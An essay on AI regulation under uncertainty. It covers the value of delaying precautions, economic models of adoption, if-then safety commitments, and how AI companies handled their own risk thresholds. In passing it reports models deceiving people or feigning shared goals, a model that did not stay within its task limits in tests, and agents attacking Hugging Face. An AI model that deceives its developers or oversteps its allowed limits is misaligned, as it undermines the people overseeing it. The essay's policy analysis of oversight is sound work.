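Money spent on a precaution often cannot be recovered. Suppose a government could make data centres install $20 billion of chips that count training operations, and there is an even chance that researchers will show within a year that developers can easily get round them. Waiting a year would save $10 billion on average, so it is the better choice unless the chips would lower that year's chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than one percentage point.

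Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only runs forwards. He distinguishes the loss of flexibility from the loss of something unique. Human extinction would involve both. But a patient who dies while a government holds back a medicine is also a unique loss, so regulators can't decide whether to be cautious based on irreversibility alone. They also have to compare what each choice would destroy.

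Laws can be hard to reverse as well. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock warn that regulatory regimes tend to last much longer than people expect, and that changing course can be slow and expensive. A moratorium meant to gain time might outlast the reason for it.

The distinction is most useful when some measures are easier to undo than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, but nobody can recall the weights once the company has published them. A rule that delayed publication but let the company sell access would preserve much of the benefit while keeping the option to withdraw the model. Researchers and small companies that want to run the model themselves would bear most of the burden.

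### What can people learn by waiting?

A pause also gives the government time to learn, but it costs more. If a year's pause in the example cost $300 billion and revealed any danger by the end, the government would pay $320 billion on average. That is better than preparing if a warning would work less than 85% of the time. But the government would learn nothing from the pause if the danger could be discovered only by using the system. Two economic models reach different conclusions about speed largely because they make different assumptions about whether this is the case.

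*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's abilities, and some can't switch back. People learn whether a disaster is coming only by waiting to see if one happens. In the main example, they start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, their estimate has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

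In that example, the two technologies are equally good at the start, and a sector should switch when

$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the extra output from switching today, where $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the output of the new and old technologies. On the right, $\mu$ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, $\lambda$ is its yearly rate of arrival and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the loss if the sector gets stuck, which is the old technology's future output plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. The damage is $\delta$ times output, $g_N$ and $g_O$ are the growth rates, and $\rho$ is the discount rate.

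Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage is one to five times output, that half the sectors get stuck with the new technology, and that the discount rate is 4%. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, their formula keeps every sector on the old technology for about 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the new technology's abilities. For the worst-affected sector, the excess damage is worth 286 years of its initial output at the lower growth rate and 2,000 years at the higher one.

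That surprising result depends on the 3.8% growth rate being so close to the 4% discount rate that damage in the distant future counts almost as much as damage today. With a 5% discount rate, full adoption would take about 36 years at the lower growth rate and 32 at the higher one, so faster progress would speed up adoption slightly.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster adoption is also better when the damage is smaller than the benefits, and they add that it may be best if regulation can prevent misuse. They find that companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early, because others bear part of the damage. One remedy is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets sectors with little potential for harm use the technology freely and keeps it out of the others until a set date.

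*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people discover harm mainly by using AI. In its two-period model, if AI is harmful and half the economy uses it in the first period, there is a 50% chance that people find out before the second. The paper compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers have a fixed chance of finding the harm regardless of how many people use AI.

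Suppose that if everyone used AI, it would bring $100 billion in benefits per period and, if it is harmful, would also do $400 billion of damage. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first, and a laboratory has a 50% chance of finding a harm if there is one. The table gives the share of the economy that should use AI in the first period. Its figures come from solving the model directly, because one of the formulas in the January 2024 manuscript has a sign error.

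| How people learn | 20% chance that AI is harmful | 27% chance that AI is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| They can't | 100% | None |
| By using AI, and can switch back | 100% | 100% |
| By using AI, but can't switch back | 69% | 45% |
| In the laboratory, and can switch back | 100% | None |
| In the laboratory, but can't switch back | None | None |

At 27%, using AI everywhere loses $8 billion on average in the first period. It is still worth doing if people can switch back, because they learn whether AI is safe and, if it is, can enjoy the benefits afterwards. If they can't switch back, learning by use makes optimists slow down and pessimists speed up. A laboratory test never gives anyone a reason to adopt sooner, and it gives optimists a reason to wait if adoption is irreversible.

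Gans's argument is persuasive for the harms he has in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, because laboratory tests can't reveal how millions of people will react to a new product. It doesn't extend to the catastrophes the exception covers, since a government can't let one happen and then switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman don't model extinction either, because they count damage as lost output. They also assume that people learn merely by waiting, which is optimistic for AI for the same reason that an idle pause is worth little.

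Gans's suggestion that governments fund alternative designs carries over better. If the leading kind of AI turns out to be dangerous, a regulator can order companies to switch designs only if a safer one exists. He compares this with nuclear power, where military priorities fixed the choice of reactor early and better designs lost out. Research on other designs is an option in Sunstein's sense, and it restricts nobody.

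### Three plans for acting later

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes them as promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't. Karnofsky calls the trigger a tripwire. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to guide a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get that help, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet these conditions shouldn't deploy the model or even keep it.

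Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about AI can all accept such a promise. If people expect the capability soon, they get protections soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect the promise to require little more than some tests. Developers also learn which protections they must build and roughly when. The tests are easier than the real task, so a developer can act when a model is close to the capability but doesn't yet have it.

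By September 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks along these lines, and 16 companies had said they would have one by early 2025. Many were vague. Google DeepMind's, for instance, didn't specify which protections went with which capability. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends such early versions because rigorous risk management might take decades, and companies could improve rough rules by using them. That is a fair argument for starting, but companies could also use it to justify rewriting a rule when it becomes inconvenient.

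Winter and Bullock oppose strict rules for now, but they too want governments to start building the ability to regulate, because it takes years to recruit experts and set up secure channels for information. They recommend mandatory reports to government, protection for whistleblowers, official testing of models, better security and higher pay for government specialists. The burden on companies would be small. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.

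They also argue that preparation makes a crude ban less likely, because a government that knows little and has no staff is likely to overreact in an emergency. This should appeal to opponents of regulation. But officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. They cite a dispute in which they say the US Department of War appeared to be punishing Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

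Inspectors and reports can show a government that it should stop a model, but the plan doesn't give it the legal power to do so. Winter and Bullock support if-then rules in general, and one such rule could grant that power within limits that a legislature sets. They also go too far in recommending that governments spend "an almost unlimited amount" on keeping options open. Even in the example of the $100 trillion danger, the option was worth at most $980 billion, and the cost-effectiveness test still applies to how a government buys it.

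Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a more specific plan in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Developers would voluntarily share their frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

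The plan has two triggers, and neither is precise. Hassabis doesn't say who decides when the tests are good enough to become compulsory, or what would be serious enough for a slowdown. The plan says "up to" 30 days, which is a maximum, so a developer could take part by handing over its model a week before release. Like other duties that begin at release, the check would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

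Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. This would avoid a period in which cooperation is optional, but the agency would be vetoing models before anyone knew whether its tests were any good. A compromise would be to make sharing compulsory at once and delay the veto. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommends accepting an offer that AI executives made to the G7 governments, if governments and civil society help write the standards and someone can enforce them.

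### What companies did when the conditions arose

Anthropic promised in its original policy to pause development if its protections fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Concern about less careful rivals is a reasonable argument for the change. But a company is most tempted to cut corners when it faces competition, so the promise now lapses when it would be most useful. Anthropic's training delay in November shows that it will still give up some time voluntarily, but no trigger required the delay.

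At OpenAI, a model did reach the trigger. The company first treated a model as "High" for cyber risk on 5 February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the highest threshold, "Critical", as its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full abilities.

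The threshold had some effect. In August, after saying that it could not rule out the Critical level, OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. But the 2024 wording that Karnofsky quotes, since revised, barred OpenAI from further developing any model still above "High" after protections. One can argue that the restrictions on Astra are the kind of protection an if-then commitment is meant to produce, and that banning a model that helps defenders find flaws would also have done harm. Still, the case shows that a company can pass its own highest warning level and have a product on the market within the week.

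Later in September OpenAI shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within the limits of its task in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This is the best evidence that companies sometimes act on bad results even when doing so costs them money. But OpenAI ran the tests and judged the results itself, and customers can't know whether it would have made the same decision if a rival had been about to launch.

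### Too late, or ignored

The main objection to triggers is that people will explain them away. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that a sensible person in 2020 might have promised to halt development if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developer's goals. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. The post concludes that companies should pause, as if they had made those promises.

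Perhaps the 2020 triggers would have been badly chosen. A model that deceives a researcher in an experiment has hurt nobody, and the experiment may be the best way to study the problem. But a company that wants to keep going would make the same argument. We can tell whether a developer has learned something or is making an excuse only if the rule states beforehand what evidence would justify lifting or changing it, and someone other than the developer judges that evidence.

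A warning may also come too late. In 2024, *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* proposed a treaty that relies on if-then commitments, which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in *Science*. The proposal was criticized as a plan to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". OpenAI's models went from "High" to "Critical" for cyber risk in less than seven months, but Winter and Bullock think a government needs years to build the capacity to respond.

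Several things have to go right for a trigger to work. Suppose tests catch a dangerous model 90% of the time, officials act on the result 80% of the time, and enough time remains in 70% of those cases. The trigger then works about half the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50%). In the example with a 2% danger, that is just under the 51% needed for preparing to be better than stopping at once.

Defenders of triggers can answer that the triggers could come earlier. Suppose an earlier trigger in the same example works 90% of the time but also stops one in ten harmless systems. It would produce more than five false alarms for every real one, but the average cost would still be about $326 billion, compared with roughly $1 trillion for the late trigger that works half the time. The $326 billion assumes that each false alarm costs the full $1 trillion, though officials could lift a mistaken halt after a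 few weeks. A larger problem may be that people start ignoring the alarms after the third or fourth false one.

Legislators can also take the decision about when a stronger measure applies away from the company. In California, a large developer may change its safety plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public can then see that the developer has dropped a commitment, but the rule doesn't prevent it from doing so. A statute could instead set the trigger and bring the stronger measure into force automatically, whether or not the developer agreed, unless officials published their reasons for withholding it.

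However, a fixed trigger can go out of date, just as a compute threshold can. Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months of the governor's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind one of the best reasoning models of the time. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency update such definitions under the supervision of elected politicians. The agency could also weaken a trigger under pressure from the industry or the White House, so the legislature might let it tighten triggers on its own but require a vote to loosen them.
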